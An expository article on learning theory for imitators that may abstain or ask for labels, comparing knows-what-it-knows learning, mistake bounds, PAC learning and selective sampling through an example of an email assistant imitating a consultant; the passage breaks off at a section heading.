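# Knows-what-it-knows learning, selective sampling and label-efficient prediction, and what they guarantee for imitators of a person

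## Learners that may ask: the setting and its terms

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying a person. The program sees what the person did in a series of situations and predicts what they would do in the next one. In some designs, the program may ask the person when it cannot tell what they would do. Learning theory has several mathematical models of such programs, which differ in what they require a program to guarantee when it is uncertain.

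Suppose a consultant, Ruth, lets an assistant program answer the meeting invitations in her mail. For each invitation, the program either replies yes or no in her name or passes the message to Ruth. If it passes on too many, it saves her little work, but if it passes on too few, a client will eventually get a reply that Ruth would never have sent. The program is the *learner*, and Ruth is the *demonstrator*, the person whose answers the learner tries to match (many papers call her the expert).

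### One round

The theory cuts the assistant's work into rounds. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out the order of events for a learner that must always answer, and later frameworks added the option of not answering. With that option a round goes like this:

1. An input arrives, in this case one invitation.
2. The learner answers, or it *abstains*, which means that it gives no answer. Papers write an abstention as ⊥, read "I don't know".
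3. The learner may receive a *label*, the demonstrator's own answer to that input.
4. The learner updates its rule, and the next input follows.

A learner *asks* when it requests the label, and *defers* when it abstains and lets the demonstrator take the action. Asking and abstaining often go together, but not always. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), for example, the learner commits to an answer before it decides whether to request the label.

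A useful guarantee must limit both errors and questions. A learner could easily avoid all errors by passing every invitation to Ruth, or take up none of her time by never asking her, but nobody would want either one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) acknowledge in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a program that asked at every step would easily satisfy their theorems about resemblance to the demonstrator, so they also prove that the questions become rare.

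### What the learner takes to be possible

The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules the learner searches. If the assistant considers only rules of the form "Ruth accepts if the invitation gives at least *k* days' notice", with *k* a whole number from 1 to 8, the class has eight hypotheses. An imitator's hypotheses are candidate policies, rules that turn a situation into an action or into probabilities over actions, and the class can be enormous. Cohen and colleagues allow any countable set, for instance every policy that a linear-time program can compute.

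The *version space* consists of the hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. If Ruth has accepted an invitation with six days' notice and declined one with two, then *k* must be 3, 4, 5 or 6. Under all four remaining rules, she accepts an invitation with seven days' notice and declines one with one day's notice. With four days' notice, she accepts under two of the rules and declines under the other two. This kind of disagreement is the simplest mathematical meaning of "unsure", and most of the frameworks build on it.

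A problem is *realizable* if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class. Ruth's case is realizable if she decides by notice alone, with one fixed cut-off. Cohen and colleagues describe realizability by saying that the imitator "can conceive of the demonstrator".

If this assumption is false, the assistant can make mistakes without asking. Suppose Ruth accepts anything from her largest client, however late it comes, but the assistant has not yet seen such a case. When that client sends an invitation with one day's notice, all four surviving rules wrongly give "no", and the assistant declines without asking. Sometimes the labels reveal that the assumption is false. If Ruth accepts at three days' notice and then refuses at five, no rule survives and the version space is empty. But nothing guarantees that this happens before the assistant wrongly declines an invitation. Cohen and colleagues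 call the assumption infeasible in many real contexts, since a computational model of a person will never quite match the person. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, study a limited relaxation in which the labels differ from some hypothesis in the class on at most *l* inputs.

### Where the inputs come from

The most familiar kind of guarantee comes from *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), which assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The learner uses a labelled sample to choose a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), that rule must be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution ("approximately").

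How large must the sample be? Blum (2020), in *Online learning*, gives a bound for rules that fit in fewer than *s* bits. Any such rule that agrees with the whole sample will do, provided the sample has at least

(1/ε) · (*s* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples. Ruth's eight candidate rules fit in three bits each, so *s* = 4, and with ε and δ both at 0.05 the formula gives 116 invitations. The assistant needs no cleverness about which surviving rule it picks. It does need next year's invitations to look like this year's.

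Online learning drops that requirement. According to Mohri's *Online Learning Basics*, it makes no assumption about the distribution, does not separate training from testing, and analyses the worst case instead of the average. Theorists express the worst case by supposing that an adversary chooses the inputs, so a guarantee must hold for every possible sequence. This does not imply that Ruth's clients are trying to trick her assistant.

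Against an adversary, it is natural to limit the total number of wrong answers, and this limit is called a *mistake bound*. *Online learning* (Blum, 2025) says that a learner has mistake bound *M* for a class if it errs at most *M* times on any sequence of examples consistent with some rule in the class. Littlestone's *halving algorithm* gives such a bound for yes-or-no answers. The learner keeps the version space and answers with the majority vote of its rules. When the answer is wrong, at least half of the rules voted for it, and the learner removes those rules. Starting from *N* rules, it can err at most log₂ *N* times, which is three for Ruth's eight rules.

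Here it matters which surviving rule the assistant follows. Suppose it always follows the lowest surviving *k*, which was harmless under PAC learning, and Ruth's true cut-off is 8. An adversary sends an invitation with one day's notice, then two, then three, and so on, and the assistant wrongly accepts the first seven. Blum gives his students the same puzzle, using a device that fails above some unknown temperature.

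A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one input as many times as it likes before introducing a new one, so an assistant with a mistake bound of three could give a thousand correct replies and then make all three errors. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, a mistake bound *M* can be converted into a PAC guarantee by having the learner keep each rule until it errs and stop once a rule has been correct on (1/ε) ln(*M*/δ) examples in a row. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) notes that a PAC guarantee cannot always be converted into a mistake bound.

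PAC learning, in the form above, and the mistake bound both assume that some rule in the class is perfect. When none is, the usual measure is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in the class over the same inputs. If the best notice rule misjudges 22 of Ruth's 200 invitations and the assistant misjudges 30, the assistant's regret is 8. Blum's lecture covers a standard method for keeping regret low. The learner gives every hypothesis a weight, shrinks the weight of each one that errs, and in each round follows a hypothesis picked with probability proportional to its weight. Over *T* rounds with *n* hypotheses, the expected number of errors exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most about 2√(*T* ln *n*). With eight rules, this bound is about 41 extra errors over 200 invitations, which is poor, and about 408 over 20,000, or about 2 per cent. The average regret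 per round falls toward zero as *T* grows, and theorists call such a learner "no-regret".

The term "no-regret" overstates the guarantee a little. If the best available rule misreads Ruth one time in five, a no-regret learner may do so too. When the demonstrator answers partly at random, we must also choose what to compare the learner with. Sekhari and colleagues use the demonstrator's most likely answer.

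### Why an imitator's inputs depend on its own actions

A reply to an invitation affects which messages arrive next, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. If the assistant accepts a lunch invitation that Ruth would have declined, the next message may be about the choice of restaurant, and the one after that about a proposal made at the lunch. The assistant's training data comes from Ruth's old correspondence, which contains no such messages because she would not have been at the lunch.

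Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how this can increase errors. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε on the inputs that the demonstrator meets. At that rate, it would make *T*ε errors on average over *T* steps. But after a first error the learner may face inputs that the demonstrator never saw and keep erring on them, so the expected total can grow as large as *T*²ε. In a thread of 20 messages with an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected total is at most 4 errors, compared with 0.2 if the rate stayed constant. For one sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, in which a learner predicts each item from its own previous guess, their formula gives about 1.9 errors at these values, roughly nine times the constant-rate figure.

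So PAC learning's fixed distribution is the wrong model for an imitator at work, even if every client behaves exactly as before. Guarantees that hold against an adversary are more suitable. One reason Li and colleagues give for letting an adversary choose the inputs is that the learner then remains usable when the inputs depend in complicated ways on its own behaviour.

A count of wrong answers may miss whether the errors can be undone. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier formal work on imitation as studying environments that restart after each episode, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Their counterexample, which is close to Ruth's case, is a sales representative who emails potential clients and cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

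### Three design choices

The frameworks differ in when the learner sees a label. In Littlestone's setting, it learns after every trial whether it was right. Zhang and Chaudhuri keep this feedback but let the learner abstain. Feedback on every trial suits an assistant whose outgoing mail Ruth reads each evening. In Li and colleagues' setting, the learner sees the label only when it abstains, and in selective sampling only when it asks. This difference matters for the halving algorithm, which improves by finding out about its errors. If Ruth never reads the replies that the assistant sends on its own, the assistant learns nothing from a wrong reply and can give the same one to every similar invitation for years.

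The settings also differ in who acts when the learner asks. In a pure prediction problem the learner can abstain and leave a blank, but an invitation needs some outcome. In Cohen and colleagues' setting the demonstrator acts, which assumes that Ruth is available before the reply is due. In selective sampling the learner's own answer stands, and the label helps only with later inputs. In some recent work nobody steps in. The learner in *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) halts permanently as soon as certain policies from its version space disagree with the one it is following, and only errors before the halt count. For example, a self-driving car that has learned on dry roads pulls over when it meets a blizzard. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), abstaining triggers a safe default whose reward is exactly zero. Whether such a default exists depends on the job. Leaving a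 lunch invitation unanswered is usually harmless, but ignoring a message about a deadline may be worse than sending a clumsy reply.

A guarantee may cover each answer or only the total error. Li and colleagues count a whole run as a failure if a single answer is inaccurate, and they require the probability of a failed run to stay below δ. Mistake bounds and regret bounds limit a sum, which counts every error equally. Three errors in ten thousand replies is a low total, but one of the three could commit Ruth to a contract. Against an adversary, the learner also cannot control which inputs the errors fall on.

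### Five positions

Different answers to these questions give five positions on what an unsure learner should guarantee.

- In knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning, the framework of Li and colleagues, every answer that the learner gives must be accurate, and the number of abstentions must stay below a bound.
- Mistake-bounded learning with abstention, which Zhang and Chaudhuri analyse, permits a fixed number of wrong answers and in exchange can need far fewer abstentions.
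- Label-efficient prediction, as Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) treat it in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, has the learner answer every time, gives it a limited budget of labels and bounds only its regret.
- In selective sampling the learner also answers every time, but it decides input by input whether to request the label, and the version of Sekhari and colleagues asks when the data so far leave the demonstrator's most likely answer in doubt.
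- The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues gives each candidate policy a probability, acts only to the extent that the leading candidates agree and otherwise defers, so that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

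## Never answer wrongly: the knows-what-it-knows model

Li and colleagues take the strictest of the five positions, requiring a learner to abstain unless it is sure of its answer. They start from learners whose actions affect which inputs they see. A weather forecaster who guesses wrong finds out the next day, but such a learner may never find out, because acting on a wrong guess can keep it from seeing the evidence against that guess. They conclude that the learner should work out which answers its data already settle before it answers at all.

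### A wrong guess that fits all the data

Their example is a route-finding task. In each episode a program walks from a start to a destination along one of three paths, and it should learn to take the one with the lowest total cost. Every edge (a stretch between two junctions) has a list of three numbers, its cost vector. The cost of crossing an edge is the weighted sum of its three numbers, with weights 1, 2 and 0 for every edge. The program is given the map and all the cost vectors but not the weights, and it sees the cost of an edge whenever it crosses one.

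| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were 1, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1,1,1], two [0,0,1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1,1,1], one [1,0,0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1,1,1], one [0,1,1], one [0,0,0] | 14 | 14 |

In the first episode the program has no cost data, so it takes the path with the fewest edges, the middle one. It sees that a [1,1,1] edge costs 3 and a [1,0,0] edge costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit both costs exactly, and a standard regression method could easily pick them. Under those weights the middle path is the cheapest, so the program takes it in every later episode and sees the same costs each time. It correctly predicts the cost of every edge it crosses, and its only errors are about the top path, which it never takes.

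A more careful program works out which costs follow from the data. The vector [0,1,1] equals [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2. An edge with [0,0,0] must cost nothing. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the program can rule it out without walking it. No linear combination of the vectors seen so far produces [0,0,1], so the cost of that edge could be anything. The program provisionally treats it as zero, which makes the top path look attractive, and walks that path in the second episode. It finds that the edge does cost zero, and it now has enough equations to solve for all three weights.

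This program can also take a path that is not the cheapest at most *d* times, where *d* is how many numbers each vector has (three here). Each time it does, it learns the cost of a vector that is not a linear combination of earlier ones, and there can be at most *d* such vectors.

### Reliable learning and Rmax

The demand that a learner never answer wrongly is older than KWIK. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learners that produce a program with three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They call a learner *reliable* if the program outputs "yes" or "no" only when that answer is correct. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program output "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

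Their example is the tax concept of a dependant, in a simplified version of the American rules. This concept may be too hard to learn from labelled cases alone, so a teacher breaks it into pieces, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teaches one piece per lesson. For each piece, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. It classifies a new person only if the surviving formulas agree at every step. For an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening generations have all died, it can answer "I don't know". It can also identify which piece caused the doubt and ask the teacher about it. Ruth's assistant could use the same method to ask her whether a sender counts as a client, which may be more informative than asking whether to accept one lunch invitation.

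Of Rivest and Sloan's two conditions, only correctness is guaranteed to hold if the inputs change. The program's "yes" and "no" answers stay correct because the surviving formulas always include the true one. Its usefulness is guaranteed only for the fixed distribution that supplied the examples, so after a change it might answer "I don't know" for everyone.

The second source is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. Brafman and Tennenholtz's Rmax algorithm (2002) estimates the probability of each next state for every state and action. It uses a statistical bound to sort these estimates into known and unknown, and steers the program toward states and actions whose estimates are unknown. This gives a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the program's policy is much worse than the best one. Li and colleagues noticed that a family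 of exploration algorithms relied on the same sorting step, and turned that step into a separate learning problem.

### The definition

Before a run begins, the learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class *H*, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a target rule *h*\* from *H*, as unhelpfully as it likes. In each round it then picks an input *x*, again without restriction, and the learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥. Writing *y* = *h*\*(*x*) for the correct output, the conditions are:

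- If the learner predicts ŷ, then |ŷ − *y*| ≤ ε. One violation makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees *y*, or a noisy observation of *y*.
- Over the whole run, the number of ⊥s is at most *B*(ε, δ), which should ideally be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe *H*.

With yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, any ε below 1 means that the answer must be right. δ allows for the chance that noisy observations mislead the learner, as when it uses a handful of Ruth's replies to estimate the probability that she accepts. When labels are exact, the basic algorithms never fail, and their bounds do not depend on ε or δ.

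*B* does not depend on how long the assistant runs. If *B* is 7, the assistant passes at most seven invitations to Ruth, whether she uses it for a month or for thirty years. An adversary can still choose when those seven come. When a surprising invitation comes late, a KWIK learner asks about it, whereas a learner in the mistake-bound model answers it wrongly.

The accuracy condition applies only in the realizable case, but the limit on abstentions must hold in every case.

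### Algorithms and their bounds

The simplest KWIK algorithm is *memorization*. The learner abstains the first time it meets an input, stores the label, and repeats that label whenever the input appears again. If there are |*X*| possible inputs, it abstains at most |*X*| times. This works for any rule, provided the labels are exact, but the learner never generalizes, so Ruth would have to answer once for every distinct invitation.

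For each input, *enumeration* computes the answer of every hypothesis in the version space. If they all agree, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the label, and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

When *h*\* is in the class, exact labels never remove it from the version space, so a unanimous answer always matches that of *h*\* and is correct. When the learner abstains, at least two of the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. Once a single hypothesis remains, the learner never abstains again, so it abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times.

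With Ruth's eight cut-off rules, the assistant asks at most seven questions, and an adversary can force all seven. Suppose her true cut-off is eight days, and invitations arrive with one day's notice, then two, and so on up to seven. Each time, the lowest surviving rule predicts yes and the others predict no, so the assistant asks. Ruth declines, which eliminates one rule. The assistant that always followed the lowest surviving rule made seven errors on the same sequence. Starting with an invitation at four days' notice would have eliminated half the rules at once, but the assistant doesn't choose which invitations arrive.

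Li and colleagues compare the two algorithms in a bar with *n* patrons. One patron is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the group in the bar whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two are. Memorization may need to abstain once for every possible group, or 2ⁿ times. Enumeration has one hypothesis for each choice of instigator and peacemaker, so it abstains at most *n*(*n* − 1) − 1 times. With 20 patrons, the limits are 1,048,576 abstentions for memorization and 379 for enumeration. The limit for enumeration assumes that each abstention rules out only one pair, but one abstention can rule out more. If a patron drinks alone and there is no fight, he is not the instigator, which rules out 19 pairs.

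The class of rules can be infinite. Suppose the rule is a hidden point in the plane, each input is another point, and the answer is the distance between them. The first label places the hidden point on a circle around the first input. The second label gives another circle, and the two normally cross at two points. Any input on the line through the first two inputs is equally far from both crossing points, so the learner can already answer correctly there. The first input off that line makes it abstain a third time, and the label it then receives identifies the hidden point. A KWIK learner can therefore answer before it has identified the rule, as long as every rule that fits the labels so far gives the same answer for the current input.

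What if the learner does not know which kind of rule applies? The *union* algorithm runs *k* KWIK learners side by side, one for each hypothesis class, and abstains if any of them abstains or if two of them disagree. It passes the label to those that abstained and discards those that predicted wrongly. Abstentions of the first kind number at most the sum of the separate bounds, and each disagreement removes at least one learner, so the total is at most

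(*k* − 1) + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ.

In the paper's example, one learner assumes that the answer is the distance from *x* to an unknown number *c*, and the other assumes a straight line. Each can abstain at most twice. The first input is 2, with label 2, and the second is 8, with label 4. Both learners abstain on these inputs, and the two labels then determine their rules. The distance learner has *c* = 4 and the line learner has *x*/3 + 4/3. The third input is 1, for which they predict 3 and 5/3. Because they disagree, the algorithm abstains, sees the label 3, discards the line learner and never abstains again. It abstained three times where the formula allows five, because each of the first two labels trained both learners.

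A related construction divides the inputs among several learners. If Ruth follows a separate rule for each client, the assistant can run one learner per client, and the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds. With *k* learners, each must keep its failure probability below δ/*k*. Rmax uses this construction for a world with *n* states and *m* actions, giving each of the *n*²*m* transition probabilities a small learner that abstains until it has seen enough transitions. According to Li and colleagues, most efficient reinforcement-learning algorithms use this approach.

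### What the guarantee gives a learner that acts

Work in reinforcement learning gives solid support to the claim that KWIK suits learners that act. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a 2015 review, points out that the framework can handle adaptive sampling with complex dependencies between data points, because its accuracy condition holds for every sequence of inputs. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) reports the general result that a reinforcement learner that builds a model of its environment is efficient if the part that learns the model is an efficient KWIK learner.

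The same paper calls the need for realizability a major limitation of standard KWIK. For yes-or-no answers the limitation is worse than it looks, because the enumeration learner's version space can never become empty, even when its class is wrong. The learner sees a label only when its surviving rules disagree, so at least one of them predicted whichever label arrives and survives. Suppose again that Ruth accepts at three days' notice but would refuse at five. After the first answer every surviving rule gives "yes" at five days, so the assistant accepts without asking and never learns of the refusal that would have shown its class to be wrong.

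Widening the class helps, but the assistant may need to ask more questions. Suppose Ruth has twelve clients, and the assistant also considers rules under which she makes an exception for one of them and always accepts. It then has 8 × 13 = 104 rules, and the enumeration bound on questions rises from 7 to 103. Szita and Szepesvári instead relax the definition so that the true environment may lie outside the class. An efficient model learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learner under their definition, but they find that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

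*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* drops the demand for accuracy on every input. It shows that any no-regret learner can produce a near-optimal policy even if its class does not contain the true model, provided that some model in the class fits the training data well and that the learner is given a good distribution of situations to explore. A KWIK learner does not need to be given such a distribution. Ruth's old correspondence would be a poor substitute for one, because it covers only situations that she got into herself.

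When a KWIK learner abstains, it sees a label, but the definition doesn't specify who acts or what happens in the meantime. The route-finding program treated an unknown cost as zero and so explored it, and Rmax also steers toward what it does not know. For choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs, Li and colleagues recommend taking an unknown option unless both payoffs are known. That is sensible when a bad choice affects only one episode, but by the same rule Ruth's assistant would accept an unfamiliar invitation just to learn the result. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent instead asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states, and follows its ordinary algorithm in states close to ones it has asked about.

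Small inaccuracies can also add up. Suppose the assistant predicts the chance that a reply will not lose the client, to within ε = 0.01. It may send replies that it rates as perfectly safe but that each carry a 1 per cent risk. After 300 of them, the chance of still having the client is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, although every prediction met the KWIK standard. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore scores a learner by the product of its per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe, and requires it to do nearly as well as its mentor over a long run. A KWIK learner could meet that standard with a much smaller ε. At ε = 0.0001, the chance of still having the client after 300 replies is about 97 per cent. But the learner would have to know roughly how long it was going to work, and with noisy labels a smaller ε means more abstentions. Exact yes-or-no labels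 avoid the problem because every answer is correct.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which an error carries infinite loss and an abstention finite loss, if the learner sees the label in every round. One wrong answer is then worse than any number of questions. Ruth might agree with this for messages that commit her to a contract, but probably not for messages about lunch, where she would only have to apologize for a wrong reply and could answer a question in a minute.

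Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bounded one, with at most *B* errors, if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. The reverse does not hold. On Ruth's eight rules, the halving algorithm makes at most three errors, while enumeration may need seven questions. For some classes the gap is exponential, which is why the 2015 review calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong".

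## Accept a few errors to save many questions

A learner allowed even one wrong answer can often skip most of the questions that KWIK learning requires. The reduction depends on the hypothesis class and is largest where a KWIK learner would ask too many questions for anyone to use it.

### From KWIK to a mistake bound to PAC

A KWIK learner that guesses instead of abstaining is a mistake-bounded learner, which can in turn be made into a PAC learner. The first conversion works because only the guesses can be wrong. The learner still gets the labels it would have received by abstaining, because the mistake-bound setting gives a label after every trial.

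In the second conversion, a learner with mistake bound *M* stops once one rule has given *m* = (1/ε) ln(*M*/δ) correct answers in a row. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs does this with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most δ/*M*. The learner can try at most *M* imperfect rules, because it changes its rule only after an error and the rule it holds after *M* errors must be perfect. The chance that it stops on a bad rule is therefore at most *M* times δ/*M*, or δ. With Ruth's eight rules, *M* is 3. If ε and δ are both 0.05, a run is 82 invitations long and the assistant needs at most 246 in all.

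Going the other way can be very expensive, or impossible.

### One error against a million questions

Suppose every invitation carries a reference code of *n* binary digits. Ruth is waiting for one particular event and wants to decline everything else, but the assistant doesn't know the event's code. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses such rules, called *singletons*, to show how badly KWIK learning can do. A mistake-bounded assistant declines everything until it wrongly declines Ruth's event, which reveals the code. A KWIK assistant may not decline a code until it is sure, so it has to ask about each new one. An adversary can send all the wrong codes first, which forces 2ⁿ − 1 questions. With 20 digits, the KWIK assistant asks 1,048,575 questions to avoid one error.

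The same problem arises with more ordinary rules than singletons. Suppose Ruth accepts an invitation exactly when it meets all of her conditions, each of which requires one of *n* features to be present or to be absent. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. A mistake-bounded learner can start from a rule that requires every feature to be both present and absent. No invitation can satisfy that rule, so the learner declines. When Ruth would have accepted, the learner drops every requirement that the invitation failed, since none of those can be hers. The first error removes *n* of the 2*n* requirements and each later error removes at least one more, so the learner makes at most *n* + 1 errors. It never drops a real requirement, so it never accepts wrongly.

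Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions to learn conjunctions. The worst case is even higher, because a conjunction that fixes all *n* features accepts exactly one combination of them. The class therefore contains every singleton, and an adversary can again force 2ⁿ − 1 questions. With 20 features, the choice is between 21 errors and more than a million questions.

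### PAC-learnable, with no mistake bound

Suppose Ruth's cut-off can now be any length of time, not just a whole number of days. This is still easy for PAC learning. The assistant uses the shortest notice that Ruth accepted in the sample as its cut-off, which may be too long but never too short. Consider the stretch of notices just above her true cut-off that makes up a fraction ε of all invitations. The assistant's rule is wrong on more than ε of invitations only if no invitation in the sample fell in that stretch. For *m* invitations, the probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which falls below δ once *m* reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε and δ both at 0.05, 60 invitations are enough.

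The assistant can't learn the same class against an adversary with any fixed limit on errors. There is always a gap between the longest notice that Ruth has refused and the shortest that she has accepted. In every round, the adversary can send an invitation with notice that falls in this gap, and whichever way the assistant replies, some cut-off consistent with Ruth's past answers makes the reply wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that abstaining doesn't solve this, because for any finite number of permitted errors the adversary can still force as many abstentions as it likes.

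The trouble comes from allowing cut-offs of unlimited precision. If the mail program records notice to the minute, eight days contain 11,520 possible cut-offs, and the halving algorithm errs at most 13 times. The three guarantees still differ greatly on finite classes like this one. With 2²⁰ possible cut-offs, a PAC learner needs the same 60 examples at the settings above, a mistake-bounded learner may make up to 20 errors, and a KWIK learner may ask up to 1,048,575 questions.

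If inputs are strings of *n* binary digits and computing time is unlimited, any class that can be PAC-learned from a number of examples polynomial in *n* also has a polynomial mistake bound, because the halving algorithm achieves one. But the halving algorithm consults every surviving rule, and there may be exponentially many. Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, proved that when the learner must run in polynomial time, some classes can be PAC-learned but not learned with a polynomial mistake bound. His proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography rests on the same assumption.

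In his class, each rule has a secret seed that generates a very long sequence of strings, each with a yes-or-no label. From any string in the sequence, a program can quickly compute any later string and its label, but it cannot feasibly compute an earlier one. An adversary presents the strings in reverse order, so the learner cannot feasibly predict the next label and errs nearly half the time. A PAC learner samples from a fixed distribution and keeps the earliest "yes" string it has seen, much as the assistant kept the shortest accepted notice. Roughly *m*/(*m* + 1) of the distribution lies after the earliest of *m* sampled strings, and the learner can compute every label in that part.

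The class stays hard in the mistake-bound model even if the learner can also ask for the labels of polynomially many inputs it chooses. So being able to ask doesn't always make up for a lack of computing power. Ruth's habits seem unlikely to contain a cryptographic sequence, and for an assistant like hers the gap between the number of errors and the number of questions matters much more.

### Why an error can teach more than a question

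Treating learning as a game between the learner and an adversary helps explain why one error can be worth a million questions. Zhang and Chaudhuri draw this game as a tree. Each branching point is an input with one branch for "yes" and one for "no", and each branch leads to the rules that agree with that label. If the learner answers, the adversary can cause an error only by taking the opposite branch, but if the learner abstains, the adversary can take either branch. The extended Littlestone dimension, which a later section covers, measures how long the adversary can keep forcing errors or abstentions.

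So a learner that answers can choose what it would learn from an error. With the reference codes, "no" is the right answer under all the surviving rules but one. If the assistant says "no" and is wrong, only that one rule remains, so the assistant has identified it. If it says "no" and is right, it has made no error and asked no question. If it asks, the adversary replies "no", and the assistant has used a question to eliminate only one rule.

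A sensible learner asks when the rules split almost evenly and answers when the split is lopsided. For an invitation with four days' notice, four of Ruth's eight cut-offs give "yes" and four give "no". Either label leaves four rules, so an error would teach the assistant no more than a question would, and Ruth would presumably prefer the question. With one day's notice, one cut-off gives "yes" and seven give "no". Asking might eliminate only one rule, while a wrong "no" would eliminate seven and settle the cut-off.

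### The minority-vote rule

Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for a learner that may make at most *k* errors and tries to limit its abstentions. If *k* is zero, this is KWIK learning. If *k* is at least log₂ |*H*|, the halving algorithm needs no abstentions.

When *k* = 1, the learner counts how many surviving rules output "yes" and how many output "no" for each input. If the smaller group has fewer than √|*H*| rules, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains. After every round it sees the label and removes the rules that gave a different answer.

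Each abstention removes at least √|*H*| rules, whichever label arrives, so the learner abstains at most √|*H*| times before its first error. If it errs, the true rule was in the minority, so fewer than √|*H*| rules survive. The learner is then allowed no more errors, so it switches to enumeration (abstaining whenever the surviving rules disagree), which adds fewer than √|*H*| abstentions. The total is at most 2√|*H*| abstentions.

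With Ruth's eight rules, the threshold is about 2.8. In the sequence that forced seven questions, invitations arrive with one day's notice, then two, and so on, and her true cut-off is eight days. The assistant now declines the first invitation, because only one rule dissents. It sees that Ruth agrees, removes that rule, and continues in the same way. It can go wrong only at seven days' notice, when the two remaining rules disagree. So the assistant asks Ruth no questions and makes at most one error.

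With more errors available, the learner works in stages. It begins with a threshold of |*H*|^(*k*/(*k*+1)) and lowers it after each error. With a million rules and two permitted errors, the first threshold is 10,000. Each abstention removes more than 10,000 rules, so there are at most 100 of them before the first error, which leaves at most 10,000 rules. The threshold then drops to 100. Again there can be at most 100 abstentions before the second error, which leaves at most 100 rules, and enumeration deals with those in at most 99 more. The general bound has the same form. There are *k* + 1 stages with at most |*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)) abstentions in each, which gives

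(*k* + 1) · |*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)).

The table gives the bound for a million rules. The last column assumes that one error is as bad for Ruth as answering 100 questions, and gives the combined total in questions.

| Errors allowed | Abstentions at most | Worst total, if an error is as bad as 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 300 | 500 |
| 5 | 60 | 560 |
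| 20 | 0 | 2,000 |

Allowing one error saves nearly a million questions, while going from five errors to twenty saves only 60. At this exchange rate the best budget is three errors, with a total of 426. On these bounds, Ruth would prefer the KWIK guarantee only if she considered one error worse than 997,999 questions.

A related, well-known puzzle makes the bound easier to remember. You have two identical eggs and want to find the highest floor of an *n*-floor building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. With two, you can use the first to jump several floors at a time and, when it breaks, use the second to check the floors in between. In a building with 100 floors, you would drop the first egg from floor 14, then 27, then 39, making each jump one floor shorter than the last, and you would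 never need more than 14 drops. For *n* floors, you need at most about √(2*n*) drops.

Sayedi and colleagues compare a learner with *k* permitted errors to a player with *k* + 1 eggs and as many floors as there are rules. A broken egg, like an error, reduces the candidates to a small group. The player chooses the floors and the learner does not choose its inputs, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. Lowering the learner's threshold as rules are eliminated corresponds to shortening the player's jumps between floors. For one error, this improves the bound from 2√|*H*| to about √(2|*H*|), or 1,414 questions for a million rules.

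Zhang and Chaudhuri later tightened the bound further with a limit on errors and abstentions combined, and proved that no deterministic learner can do better on finite sets of cut-off rules. For Ruth's eight rules and one permitted error, their learner's errors and abstentions total at most three, including at most one error. By comparison, a KWIK assistant might ask seven questions, and the halving algorithm might make three errors.

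#### Where the permitted errors fall

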